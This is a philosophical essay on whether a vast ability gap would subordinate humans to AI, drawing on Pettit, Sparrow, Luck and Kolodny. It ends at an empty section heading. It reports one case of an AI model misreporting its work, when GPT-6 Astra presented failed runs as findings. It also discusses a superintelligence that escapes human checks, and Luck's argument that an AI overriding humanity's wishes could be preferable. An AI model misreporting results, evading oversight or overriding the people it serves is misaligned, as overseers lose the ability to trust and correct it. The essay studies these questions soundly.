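# Whether a vast gap in ability alone would subordinate humans to AI systems

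## The question and the distinctions it needs

An ability gap is a large difference in how much two parties can bring about. Such gaps are common among people. A surgeon, for example, can remove a tumour that her patient could not. A gap between people and an AI system could be much larger, and could extend to nearly everything people do, from proving theorems to managing a power grid. Political philosophers have long studied what makes one party subordinate to another, as a servant is to a master, and in their usual examples the superior party gives orders, makes threats or holds others back. The question here is whether people would still be subordinate to an AI system that can bring about vastly more than any human being but commands nobody, threatens nobody and blocks nobody's choices.

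Familiar cases do not settle whether a vast gap in ability alone would subordinate humans to AI systems. Hardly anyone thinks that a club player stands beneath the world chess champion in a way that merits complaint, but gaps in ability between adults are narrow. The champion may also need the club player to fix her roof, and the same laws bind them both. The gaps between adults and infants, or between people and farm animals, are wider, but there the more capable party also decides where the other sleeps and what it eats. Because ability and control always come together in those relations, they cannot show which of the two puts one party beneath the other.

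An ability gap might matter as a cause of subordination. A very capable system could easily gain control over people or make itself indispensable to them, and that would be a reason to worry about the gap even if the gap alone did no harm. A bolder claim is that the gap by itself is subordination, so nothing further has to happen. A person can accept the causal claim and reject the bolder one. Many people think this way about money. They object when a rich man buys influence over a legislature, but they don't object to an equal fortune that its owner cannot spend on politics.

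### Power, interference, domination and subordination

Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes. Power-over is an agent's ability to affect what another agent can do or get. Suppose a woman's neighbour is much stronger than she is. His strength gives him power-to, because he can shift a fallen tree without help, and power-over, because he can stand in her gateway and stop her leaving. But the two can occur separately. If he moves to another continent, he is just as strong but can no longer block her gateway. A frail official who could not lift the tree still has power over her if he can refuse her a building permit.

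Someone has comparative power when they have more power over third parties than another person has, whether or not they have power over that person. Suppose a woman's neighbour sits on a board that allots school places in the next district. He has power over the families there and she has none, but the board's decisions don't affect her.

Interference is narrower than power-over because it is something an agent does. The philosopher Philip Pettit says an agent interferes with a person by removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of her options. The neighbour removes an option if he locks the woman's gate. If he charges her a toll, he replaces a free walk with a costly one. If he falsely tells her that the road is flooded, he misrepresents what she can do. A credible threat to do any of these things also counts as interference.

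Domination is being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent uses it. The standard example is a kind slaveholder who lets the people he enslaves marry as they like and keep what they earn, and who never hits them. He could start interfering at any time, and only his own inclination stops him. Neorepublicans, the school of thought around Pettit, treat domination as the main political evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), they think the wrong lies in the slaveholder's capacity to interfere rather than his willingness to do so.

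The word "unchecked" matters as much as the word "power". The strong neighbour could block the gateway any morning, but the woman can call the police, and he knows it. Without the police, the courts and everyone else who might help her, the same man would dominate her, though he would be no stronger. So domination can change without any change in ability. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of domination as typically involving an imbalance of power, a lack of constraint and, on most accounts, injustice. Nothing in that description implies that an imbalance alone is enough.

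Neorepublicans add that only an agent can dominate, meaning something with a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. A storm can close a road as effectively as a neighbour can, but it doesn't literally dominate anyone. Whether AI systems are agents in this sense has to be argued before the condition can be applied to them.

Subordination, or inferiority, means ranking below someone else in a social hierarchy. It often accompanies domination, but the two are different. A footman in a great house might have to rise when a titled guest comes in, address him by his title and give way to him on the stairs, even though the law fully protects the footman from the guest and he can leave for another post on a week's notice. It is hard to find anything in the footman's life that the guest could interfere with, yet the footman ranks lower. Domination without subordination also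 seems possible. A gunman who stops a traveller on an empty road has her at his mercy for ten minutes, but it would be odd to call him her social superior. Both descriptions can be disputed, but they are plausible enough that an argument about domination does not automatically apply to subordination.

### Equality as a relation between people

The concern with standing belongs to relational egalitarianism, the view that equality concerns how people stand to one another and not only what they have. Wilson (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, a review of Niko Kolodny's book of that name, traces the current debate to Elizabeth Anderson's essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). Many egalitarians of the time were arguing about what to share out (money, welfare, opportunity) and how far to compensate people for bad luck. Anderson replied that the aim should be to end oppression and build a society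 whose members deal with one another as equals. On her view, one person could still be subordinate to another with the same income. If equality were only a matter of shares, a vast difference in ability would be an inequality by definition, leaving only the remedy to discuss, but if equality is a matter of standing, the size of the gap does not by itself establish that anyone is subordinate. Wilson also observes that, after a quarter of a century of work, it is still difficult to specify what social equality is, or why it should matter to people who are not already egalitarians. Kolodny's own proposal is that people have claims against being set beneath others in power, authority or regard. This literature assumes that both parties are people who share a social world, so applying it to a machine requires a further argument.

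### Three test cases

Real relations tend to mix ability with control and reliance, so the competing views are easier to test on invented systems that separate them. The three systems below have the same ability gap over humanity. Each can out-think and out-build every person and every human institution at any task. No person or company directs any of them. If someone did, the power would belong to that person, and the case would be the familiar one of people ruling people. Everybody knows that the systems exist and what they can do.

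The *distant system* is a hypothetical AI that people built and launched, and that is now so far away that nothing it does will ever reach Earth. It may be dismantling moons or proving theorems, but it cannot affect any human choice. It has immense power-to and no power-over. A mathematician who suspects that it has already solved her problem might lose heart, but her discouragement comes from her own beliefs about the system. The system itself cannot add or remove any of her options.

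The *idle system* could block any human choice. It could jam every lock, rewrite every message and ground every aircraft, and no court or army could stop it. But it never does any of this, and nobody relies on it. People grow their food, staff their hospitals and govern themselves exactly as they would if it did not exist. Either good will or complete indifference would explain its inaction.

The *provider* runs the supply of food, electricity and medicine. It could stop at will but never does. It has no other way to block a choice, so it cannot close a road, read a letter or keep anyone from voting. People depend on it, meaning that they rely on a relation they cannot leave without serious loss. They could go back to running farms and power stations themselves, but they would go through some very bad years. The closest human parallel is the owner of a village's only well who has never turned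 anyone away.

| | Ability gap | Power to block human choices | Human reliance on the system | Use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant system | Vast | None | None | Nothing to use |
| Idle system | The same | Any choice | None | Never |
| Provider | The same | Only by stopping supplies | Food, electricity, medicine | Never |

The distant system tests the ability gap alone, because it has no other relation to anyone on Earth. Anyone who thinks people are subordinate to it must think the gap is enough to make them so. The gap is the same with the idle system, so someone who objects to that system but not the distant one must think something else accounts for the difference, and power-over is the obvious candidate.

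The comparison between the idle system and the provider is harder to interpret because they differ in two ways. People rely on the provider but not on the idle system, which has far greater reach. Someone who finds the provider worse is probably responding to dependence, while someone who finds the idle system worse may be responding to its reach, and might think differently of a provider that could also jam locks and rewrite messages. A system with both features is perhaps more likely than any of the three, but it would be useless as a test because any objection to it could rest on either feature.

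The provider is also a hard case for the definition of interference. Customers lose an option when a baker closes his shop for good, but few of them would accuse him of interfering in their lives. The accusation is more plausible against the owner of the only well who closes it. Taking an option away differs from ceasing to supply one, and it is not obvious which of these the provider has the power to do. If ceasing to supply is not interference, the provider has no power to interfere, and anyone who still thinks it puts people in a bad position needs an objection other than domination.

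### How large the gap is in late 2026

These cases suppose a vast gap in ability, but the real gap is uneven. In mathematics it is already wide in places. In September 2026 a group of 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI resolved a Millennium Prize problem by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A release in early October covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had put to a model, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics. They included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991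 problem about how waves focus; 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that the proof holds in every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures. Models do less well at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily business of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, the best models satisfied 65% of the points on which Epoch would grade a member of staff, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged that every one of the tasks would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it. On one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with so small a token budget, the allowance of text for each run, that 22% of the runs could return no answer,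 and it then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, and Epoch has already handed part of its routine chart-making to one of them.

The mathematical results provide a real example of an ability gap affecting someone's life. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, had, like others, spent decades trying and failing to prove that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions that would upset what mathematicians expect of the prime numbers. OpenAI's early October release included a proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), Granville said seeing it was "quite emotional", because "it's what I really tried to do." Nobody had given him an order or threatened him. He did lose the chance to be the first to prove the result, but a faster human colleague could have taken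 that from him in the same way, and it would be odd to call losing a race interference. The proof did not close the subject either, since within weeks mathematicians were posting simpler versions, several of them worked out with AI models. If a difference in ability were enough to subordinate people to an AI system, one would expect to see it in a case like Granville's. Still, his case does not isolate the effect of ability, because OpenAI chose which problems to give the model and when to publish the answers.

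## The view that an unchecked power to interfere is enough

Granville lost a race to a model that had no means of stopping his work on the problem. Neorepublicans think that domination makes people unfree, so for them a great deal depends on whether a stronger party has such means. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied this view to AI systems far more capable than people. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replied that living under such a system might not be so bad. The idea behind their dispute is several centuries old and holds that a party nobody can resist is in charge for that reason alone.

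### Irresistible power in Hobbes and Hume

Thomas Hobbes thought that rulers normally get their right to rule from an agreement among the people they govern, but he made an exception for God. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that God's right to rule comes from "irresistible power", not from any gratitude people might owe him for creating them. Hobbes believed that everyone has a natural right to everything, including a right to reign over everybody else. Nobody is strong enough to enforce that right, so people give it up for their own safety and appoint a sovereign. A man whom no one could resist would have had no reason to give it up. Hobbes concludes that "the dominion of all men adhereth naturally" to anyone with such power. He accepts that God may therefore afflict the innocent, and cites Job, who protests that he has done nothing to deserve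 his suffering. God answers by pointing to his own power and does not accuse Job of any sin.

Hobbes distinguishes having a right to rule from ruling. God's power extends to animals, plants and stones, but Hobbes says it is only a metaphor to call these his kingdom, because a king properly governs by his word, promising rewards to those who obey and threatening those who don't. He also denies that God's subjects include people who think God takes no interest in human conduct, because they recognise no commands as God's. They remain within God's power: "men may shake off their ease, but not their yoke". People would be in much the same position with the idle system. It gives no commands, so by Hobbes's standard it has no subjects, but everyone is within its power, and it would have the right to rule them if it ever chose to.

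David Hume considered a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures "intermingled with men" but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would require nothing of them. The creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume argued that rules of justice get their authority from being useful, and the stronger side would gain nothing by keeping rules with creatures that could never cause it trouble. He would not call the two groups a society, because a society needs some equality and this relation would consist of command and obedience.

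Hume had human beings in mind as the stronger party. If an AI system takes their place and people take the place of the weaker creatures, his argument implies that the system would owe people kindness but not justice. But his example includes more than a gap in ability, because the two species live side by side and the stronger takes whatever it wants. Hume also imagines people who have no dealings with one another. He thinks justice would have no place among them either, though none of them rules over another. The distant system is closer to this second example. Hume also gives a reason to be cautious when a group claims to be irresistible. He says that their superiority over the peoples he calls Indians tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the position of the stronger species, and that they threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

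Hobbes thinks overwhelming power gives its holder a right, and Hume thinks it cancels the holder's duties of justice and leaves compassion as the only check. Neither says that the weaker party has been wronged. Neorepublicans start from the same facts but conclude that a person whose only protection is someone else's compassion is unfree and has a legitimate complaint.

### Pettit's definition and the eyeball test

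In *Republicanism* (1997), which both Sparrow and Luck quote, Pettit sets three conditions for domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, can do so "on an arbitrary basis", and can do so in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in this sense when its holder can use it or not as they please, and nothing forces them to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. In later work Pettit expressed the same idea as interference that the person affected does not control. A tax office and a protection racket might take the same sum from a shopkeeper each month, but she has a say only over the tax, which she and her fellow citizens can vote to change.

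Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains why a power can matter before anyone uses it. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of the view that freedom is the absence of interference, had compared being free to having open doors ahead. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any door at will. A woman may walk through whichever door she likes, but she does so because the doorkeeper lets her, and Pettit says the doorkeeper has "standby" control over her choice. He thinks an employer has such control if the law lets him dismiss workers at will, as does a husband if law or custom gives him powers his wife lacks, even if he would rather not have them. He treats domination as a matter of degree that depends on how easily and safely the other agent could interfere, how much it could damage a person's options, and whether its advantage is lasting or, like a mugger's,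 due to luck.

Any society leaves its members with some power to interfere with one another, so Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People pass if they can look each other in the eye without an imbalance in the power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, whatever they feel. A defiant servant who stares down a master with unchecked power over him is still unfree, and a timid man can be free even if he cannot meet the gaze of a neighbour bound by the same laws. People can also pass despite large inequalities of other kinds. Pettit allows that some citizens may travel in private planes, or be influential enough to speak through the mass media, while the rest cannot. A difference in ability seems to be another such inequality. By Pettit's standard, a person who is hopelessly outclassed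 has no reason to be deferential unless the more able party can also interfere with her.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers had control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have responded to this prospect by working on the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence goes on caring about human interests. A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field of thought. Sparrow says he cannot judge how likely such a system is, but he assumes for the sake of argument that one may be coming. He argues that solving the Friendly AI problem would not make being a pet any more attractive.

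Sparrow calls a dog enslaved even if its kind owner lets it roam the house, because it can roam only for as long as the owner allows. He rejects the objection that a friendly AI's power over people would not be arbitrary if it interfered with them only for their own good, since a dictator who acts only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. Following Pettit, he holds that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest it and resist it when they disagree.

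Suppose the system asked people what they wanted, listened to their debates and carried out their decisions, more like a civil service than a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, and he accepts that people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he says that power has to be "hostage to reason". A free people's government must listen to reason and justify what it does in terms that citizens accept. It must also be a hostage, in the sense that citizens who are not convinced can stop it, if necessary by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could give excellent reasons, but the writers Sparrow is criticising think it could also outwit any human attempt to limit its power, which is why they are so anxious for it to be friendly. If they are right, only the system's own wish not to harm people would protect them. Sparrow takes the premise that no check would hold from these writers.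 He gives only a few paragraphs to a system designed never to want to interfere, and doubts both that it would count as an agent and that anyone could build it.

Sparrow finds the same result with the eyeball test. People would have a strong incentive to pander to the system, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. People might also live in fear, and they would find it hard to plan while wondering how their superiors would react. He concludes that a concern for human freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence.

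This argument depends on the power to interfere, but Sparrow does not always distinguish that power from ability. He says that people and a superintelligence could never deal with each other on equal terms, simply because people would be inferior to it. Taken by itself, that reason would also condemn the distant system and a club player's relation to the world chess champion. His next sentence mentions the power that even a friendly superintelligence would have over people, which is enough for the republican argument. The comparison with pets also brings in much that the argument does not need. An owner buys the dog, feeds it, shuts it in at night and has it neutered, while the idle system does none of these things to anyone.

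Pandering is a doubtful sign of domination when the system is idle. Dogs beg because begging works, and people might likewise think it worthwhile to stay on good terms with a friendly system. But if the system were completely indifferent to them, flattery would achieve nothing and they would have no reason to defer to it. They could still have a reason to fear it, though how good a reason depends partly on how likely the system is to change its behavior. Pettit's definition therefore gives a firm answer here, while his eyeball test gives a much less certain one. The test is even less certain in Sparrow's version, because he uses it to find out whether people feel dominated and assumes that their feelings are usually accurate. People whose families had lived alongside a quiet system for three hundred years might not feel dominated, but on Pettit's version of the test, that would not settle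 whether they were free.

### Luck's reply

Luck thinks a great deal depends on whether the best outcome is a good one. People board aeroplanes despite the small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that everybody survived after several traumatic days, they would stay at home without asking about the odds. In the same way, if the best that a superintelligence could offer is life as a pet, and that life is bad, nobody needs to calculate the chance of something worse. Luck sets out Sparrow's argument as follows, in slightly different words:

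1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

The step from domination to AI needs support of its own, and Luck supplies it with two further premises:

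5. If people should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want there to be anything with the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
6. A friendly superintelligent AI would have that capacity.

Luck then puts God in the place of the AI. The argument seems to work as before, and its conclusion is that people should not want God to exist. Plenty of people do want God to exist, including some who don't believe in him. If they find Sparrow convincing, they must either identify a relevant difference between God and a friendly AI or give up one of the premises. Luck has in mind God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes him: all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore always doing what is best. But Luck says the argument works for any God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI. He says it works even for a God who has never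 intervened in the world and perhaps never will, and such a God is very close to the idle system.

Luck finds no difference between God and a friendly superintelligence in this respect. God would know better than people do what was good for them, but Pettit counts it as domination when someone overrides a person's choices on the basis of a rival view of her interests, however well meant. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove him if they disagreed, or look him in the eye as an equal. So Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them less free. He denies only that this has to be bad, and he rejects the premise that people should want to be free, at least without limit.

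Luck defends this by imagining two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that transform human life and, despite the system's efforts, make people decadent. Afraid of losing their luxuries, people decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the system cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck says the system that steps in is the better one to have, even though it dominates people and acts against what they want at the time.

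Luck's other comparison is with parents. The political philosopher Anca Gheaus argued in 2021 that parents should have the power to dominate their children, because removing it would sacrifice adequate care and intimacy, which matter more to the children. She also thinks parents should choose the least dominating way of raising them. Luck acknowledges that adults are not in the position of children, but he uses the example to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

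Luck concludes from these cases that people should want what he calls "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to do so. Such a dominator would not step in every time someone behaved badly, since interference itself reduces freedom. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly. Luck is not particularly confident that a real superintelligence would be like this. He claims only that, if it were, the loss of freedom would not be what made its existence bad.

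The story about the two futures is a weaker objection to Sparrow than it seems. Both futures contain a superintelligence, and Sparrow proposes not building one. Without it, people might never acquire the technologies that corrupt them, or any means of attacking another planet. Republicans also agree that somebody should stop people from harming others, as long as the power to do so is itself controlled. Pettit thinks that even a convicted prisoner can have the status of a free person if she lives under the same system of protections as everyone else. An unchecked rescuer is needed only if, as Luck imagines, all of humanity goes bad together and nobody is left who could be trusted with the controls. That could happen, and if it did, a power that no human could check might do some good that nothing else could. But that possibility is a weak reason to want such a power over people who aren't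 planning any such harm.

The example of parents has limits too. A parent's power ends when the child grows up, and courts, teachers and relatives restrain it until then. Gheaus's argument also depends on intimate care being a good that children cannot get in any other way. Luck would have to name something that adults need and can get only from a power they cannot check. The provider's supplies might qualify if people could not live without them, but people could return to running their own farms and power stations, though with serious hardship.

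### Whether the comparison with God refutes Sparrow

An argument by parallel works only if the parallel conclusion is false, and some people think it is true that we should not want God to exist. Rauser (2018), in *He sees you when you're sleeping*, quotes Christopher Hitchens, who said in a 2008 debate with his brother that to want God was to want an "unalterable, unchallengeable, tyrannical authority". Hitchens had in mind a God who uses his power, by watching people in their sleep, convicting them of thought crimes and punishing them after death. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God because "I don't want the universe to be like that". Luck and Ellerby (2012), in *Should We Want God Not to Exist?*, defended hopes of this kind. They argue that a man may believe his sick sister needs an expensive drug and still hope that she recovers without it. Likewise, someone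 who believes the world would be worse without God may still hope that he does not exist, as long as she is not certain and hopes that things would turn out no worse. Their defence does not concern domination, but it suggests that Luck himself did not regard the hope as absurd.

Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, gave the name "anti-theism" to the view that people should want God not to exist. An anti-theist can agree that God is perfectly good and still think that his existence would not be good. Kahane suggested that if God existed nobody could have complete privacy, solitude or independence, and that a person who had built her identity around such things might find her life robbed of meaning. In a later paper, *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, he says he has also argued that people would lack full moral equality and would be "deeply dependent subordinates" with a part to play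 in God's plan. Kahane does not blame God for any of this. God is all-knowing by nature, so he would know everyone's thoughts without prying.

Kahane distinguishes a narrow anti-theist claim, that God's existence would make things worse in some particular respect, from a wide one, that it would make things worse overall. Sparrow makes a narrow claim about AI when he says that the loss of freedom is a strong reason against building a superintelligence, but admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets. He seems to make a wide claim when he calls the future that Minsky imagined dystopian whether or not the AI is friendly. In Luck's numbered version, "should not want" could express either claim.

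If Sparrow's claim is narrow, the parallel shows only that people would lose some freedom if God existed, which a believer can accept. Rauser, a Christian theologian, sees no merit in talk of masters and slaves, but he agrees that people would have no privacy from God and thinks they should want God to exist anyway. If Sparrow's claim is wide, it matters what people get in exchange for their freedom. Someone might consistently think that eternal life is worth the loss of freedom and that longer holidays are not. The two cases also differ because people can decide not to build a superintelligence but have no say in whether God exists. And Swinburne's God cannot fail to be good, while the goodness of an AI would depend on its engineers. Sparrow can therefore accept that God would dominate people without giving up anything he says about AI.

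An argument in Kahane's later paper also bears on optimal freedom, although he applies it only to God. Some philosophers hold that God's existence could not make things worse overall, because a good God permits an evil only to secure a greater good or prevent a greater evil. Kahane replies that this principle implies only that a world with God and the evil is better than a world with God and without the evil. It implies nothing about a world without God. Similarly, a dominator that interferes only when it should acts for the best once it exists, but it does not follow that people are better off with it than without it. Luck claims only that the loss of freedom would not count against such a dominator. Even that seems too strong, because his own dominator holds back from minor wrongs to avoid taking away some of people's freedom, and that loss still counts against interference when the interference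 is justified overall.

Luck shows that even if a system would dominate people, it does not follow that it would be better if the system did not exist. But his dispute with Sparrow is about what people's freedom is worth, and they agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. It is less clear whether it would also make them subordinate. Kahane's phrase about subordinates does not help much, because he is describing people whom God made, who depend on God and who have a role in God's plan. The idle system did not make anyone, nobody relies on it, and people have no part in any plans it may have.

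### The three systems

On Pettit's definition, the distant system dominates no one, because it cannot interfere. The idle system, if it is an agent, dominates everyone in everything they do. Someone who shares Sparrow's view has to say that people living alongside the idle system are unfree, even though their lives go exactly as they would have without it. The two systems have the same abilities, so the gap in ability cannot explain why only one of them dominates people.

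In an intermediate case, the distant system could come back, but the journey would take five hundred years and use up nearly all its fuel. On Pettit's account, domination lessens as interference becomes harder and more burdensome, so the system would hardly dominate anybody now alive. It would dominate people more as it got closer, or if it found an easier way to travel, even though the ability gap would stay the same.

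The provider is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether refusing to supply something counts as interference. Pettit gives some reason to think that the provider dominates people. He wants the law to guarantee everyone basic security, since people who are hungry or homeless may have to rely on others' offers, whether generous or exploitative, which exposes them to domination. The provider cannot stop anyone from voting, but it could threaten to cut off electricity for the winter to any town that elects a mayor it opposes. By attaching such conditions to its supplies, it could pressure people in choices unrelated to food, power or medicine, provided it could find out what they had chosen. A neorepublican who accepts that such a threat is interference will say that the provider already dominates people, because it could make the threat whenever it liked.

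On this view, domination does not even require an ability gap. Suppose that engineers gave control of every lock, message and aircraft to a system about as clever as an average clerk, and then could not take it back. That system would dominate people as thoroughly as the idle system does. Neorepublicans still have good reason to worry about a vast gap, because a system that can out-think everyone is likely to find ways to interfere with people's choices and escape whatever checks they devise. The gap is therefore a likely cause of domination, but it would not produce domination without the power to interfere.

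## The view that inferiority needs a social relation as well

Sparrow and Luck think people would be dominated, but being dominated need not mean ranking below anyone, and Niko Kolodny thinks people mainly have reason to object to inferior rank. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the claim not to be set beneath another person explains better than domination does what is wrong with having a master. His account is stricter than Pettit's because it requires a social relation between the two parties. It is also broader, because one party can be superior to another without having power over them.

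### What claims against inferiority explain

Kolodny starts with two kinds of claim that most political philosophers accept. A claim to improvement is a claim on others to make one's life better when they can do so fairly and without too much trouble, for example by providing clean water. A claim against invasion is a claim that others keep their hands off one's body and perhaps one's property. He then looks for common complaints that fit neither kind, the most important of which is about the state. As Wilson explains, we can imagine an ideal state that meets everyone's claims to improvement and uses force almost entirely in justified defence. Many people would still think they had a complaint against it. Kolodny traces this complaint to the fact that a state sets some people over others. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, quotes his remark that the state is, "when the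 robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

Kolodny finds similar complaints at work. In a draft paper, *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he imagines a boss who has good business reasons to dismiss an employee and equally good reasons to keep him. The boss could dismiss him without wronging him, but says he can stay if he washes the boss's car. Kolodny argues that the boss wrongs the employee, even though the employee has, if anything, a better choice than he was entitled to, and nobody has touched him or his belongings. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, thinks the example is an ordinary threat, because the employee can no longer keep his job without washing a car. Another of Kolodny's examples avoids this objection. A boss who could reasonably have offered no overtime gives two hours to one worker and none to another who is just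 like him. The second worker is no worse off than if the boss had offered none to anyone, but he has a complaint. A driver who picks up one hitchhiker and passes the next does not wrong anyone in this way. Kolodny thinks the difference is that workers are already under the boss's power and authority, so favouritism makes them subject to the boss personally.

Sharp objects that Kolodny does not say what interest claims against inferiority protect. Claims to improvement rest on an interest in living a good life, but nothing comparable supports claims against inferiority. It is also not obvious why being under someone's power and receiving less respect than others should belong to the same complaint. These gaps are serious when the superior party might be an AI system, because Kolodny's main argument is that anyone who rejects claims against inferiority must give up firm convictions about corruption,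 discrimination and the state. The argument gives little guidance about a machine that could stop people from doing anything but never does, since few people have firm convictions about such a case.

### Power over someone and power compared with someone

For Kolodny, a hierarchy is made up of three inequalities. The first is an inequality in power, which he understands more broadly than Pettit does. In the draft on workplaces, power includes the ability to withhold goods from someone or to shape their surroundings. So the provider has power over people whether or not cutting off their electricity would count as interference. Another is an inequality in authority, which is the ability to give commands that people generally obey, whether or not they ought to. None of the three imagined systems gives commands, so none has authority. A system that only gave advice would not have authority either,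 even if everybody always took the advice.

Regard is favourable treatment by others. Kolodny objects only to unmerited inequalities of regard, so mathematicians do not become a system's inferiors by admiring it for its proofs. But regard can be unequal even when power is equal. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines a law that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on Black people, although the two penalties deter attackers equally well. The law gives white people no more power, but it treats them as mattering more.

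Bondage is Kolodny's extreme case of power over someone, and an enslaved person has a particular master. Caste is his extreme case of comparative power, authority and regard. Someone in a low caste may have no particular master, but every member of a higher caste counts as her superior. Kolodny adds that people at the top of such a structure may have no power to affect those at the bottom. In his example, drivers in a country pick up white hitchhikers but not Black ones. Refusing someone a lift does not seem to interfere with their choices, and the white hitchhikers are not doing anything to anyone, but they can get around and the Black hitchhikers cannot. He suggests calling the white hitchhikers a dominant group, though not a dominating one.

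A person could therefore be subordinate, through comparative power, to an AI system that could never interfere with that person's choices. In Kolodny's definition, the superior must have more power than the inferior over others in some group they both belong to. A hermit who deals with nobody would not become inferior just because two strangers on another continent had unequal power.

### Exercise, endorsement and submission

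If an inequality of power were enough for inferiority, everyone would be beneath the idle system as soon as it was switched on. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, finds a further requirement in Kolodny's book. On his reading, one person is subordinate to another only within a genuine relationship, and only if at least one of the following is true:

- The stronger party exercises its power.
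- The stronger party endorses the inequality. It might welcome its position, exploit it by accepting gifts meant to placate it, want the weaker party to submit, or want others to think more highly of it because of its power.
- The weaker party submits. Belief in the other's power makes her afraid or concerned about how the other might use it, or grateful that the other uses it kindly or leaves it alone. Acting as though she had such feelings also counts, even if she is pretending.

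Other readers find something similar in the book. Wilson says Kolodny treats endorsement as essential to whether an objectionable hierarchy exists. Icardi says relations of inferiority involve only power that the superior exercises. Her example is a gentle giant who could interfere with a whole community whenever he liked but does not want to, so he goes to live on a nearby hill. Neorepublicans generally say he dominates the villagers, while Kolodny, as Icardi understands him, would say they are not his inferiors. Icardi's version is stricter than Pettit's, because villagers who lived in fear of the giant would meet the submission condition even if he never came down from the hill.

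Kolodny's own shorter definitions are less clear. The draft on workplaces says that inferiority can consist in one person having more power over another than the other has in return. It mentions no need for exercise, endorsement or submission, though it does require an ongoing relation. But bosses use their power every day, so a definition written for workplaces did not need to cover power that nobody uses.

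Pettit goes further and calls subordination "essentially subjective". On his view, the weaker party must presumably notice that the stronger party exercises or endorses its power. This is hard to reconcile with a passage from Kolodny's book that Valliere discusses in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*. If people discovered that they had been living in relations of inferiority that nobody had recognised, at least some of them would complain about the time before the discovery, when by Pettit's standard there was no subordination. Kolodny's conditions, as Pettit quotes them, can accommodate this complaint because they require the stronger party to welcome or exploit its power but do not require anyone to notice. Pettit seems to have added that second requirement himself.

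The difference would matter if the idle system secretly enjoyed knowing that it could stop any human project. Nobody would be subordinate to it on Pettit's version, but it would be endorsing the inequality on Kolodny's wording. People in a genuine relationship with it could then be its inferiors without any way of finding out.

### Whether people who adjust their plans have submitted

By Kolodny's conditions, people submit to the idle system if they fear it or are grateful for its restraint, even if they don't change anything they do. Other people might also change their plans. Suppose a town wants to build a radio transmitter on a hill, and the council moves it to a worse site in case the signal annoys the system, which has never expressed any view about transmitters. The council has still submitted, because it gave way out of concern about what the system might do. A mathematician who abandons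 a problem because she assumes the system has already solved it has not submitted, since she isn't worried about anything it might do to her.

But the condition seems to cover too much. Suppose an engineer fits the hospital doors with mechanical bolts because he thinks there is a small chance that the system will jam the locks. Since he is concerned about a hostile use of its power, the condition appears to make him its inferior. Yet he would fit the same bolts to guard against a solar storm, and that wouldn't be submission to the sun. The council, by contrast, tried to guess what the system wanted and gave those imagined wishes weight because of the system's power. That seems to be submission, even without bowing or flattery. A condition that covered only this kind of deference would let people take precautions without becoming inferior.

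This view would still make a person's standing depend partly on her own temperament. If one of two sisters arranged her life around what she thought the system wanted, and the other never thought about it, only the first would be beneath the system, even if it treated them both in exactly the same way.

### Pettit's comparison of the two ideals

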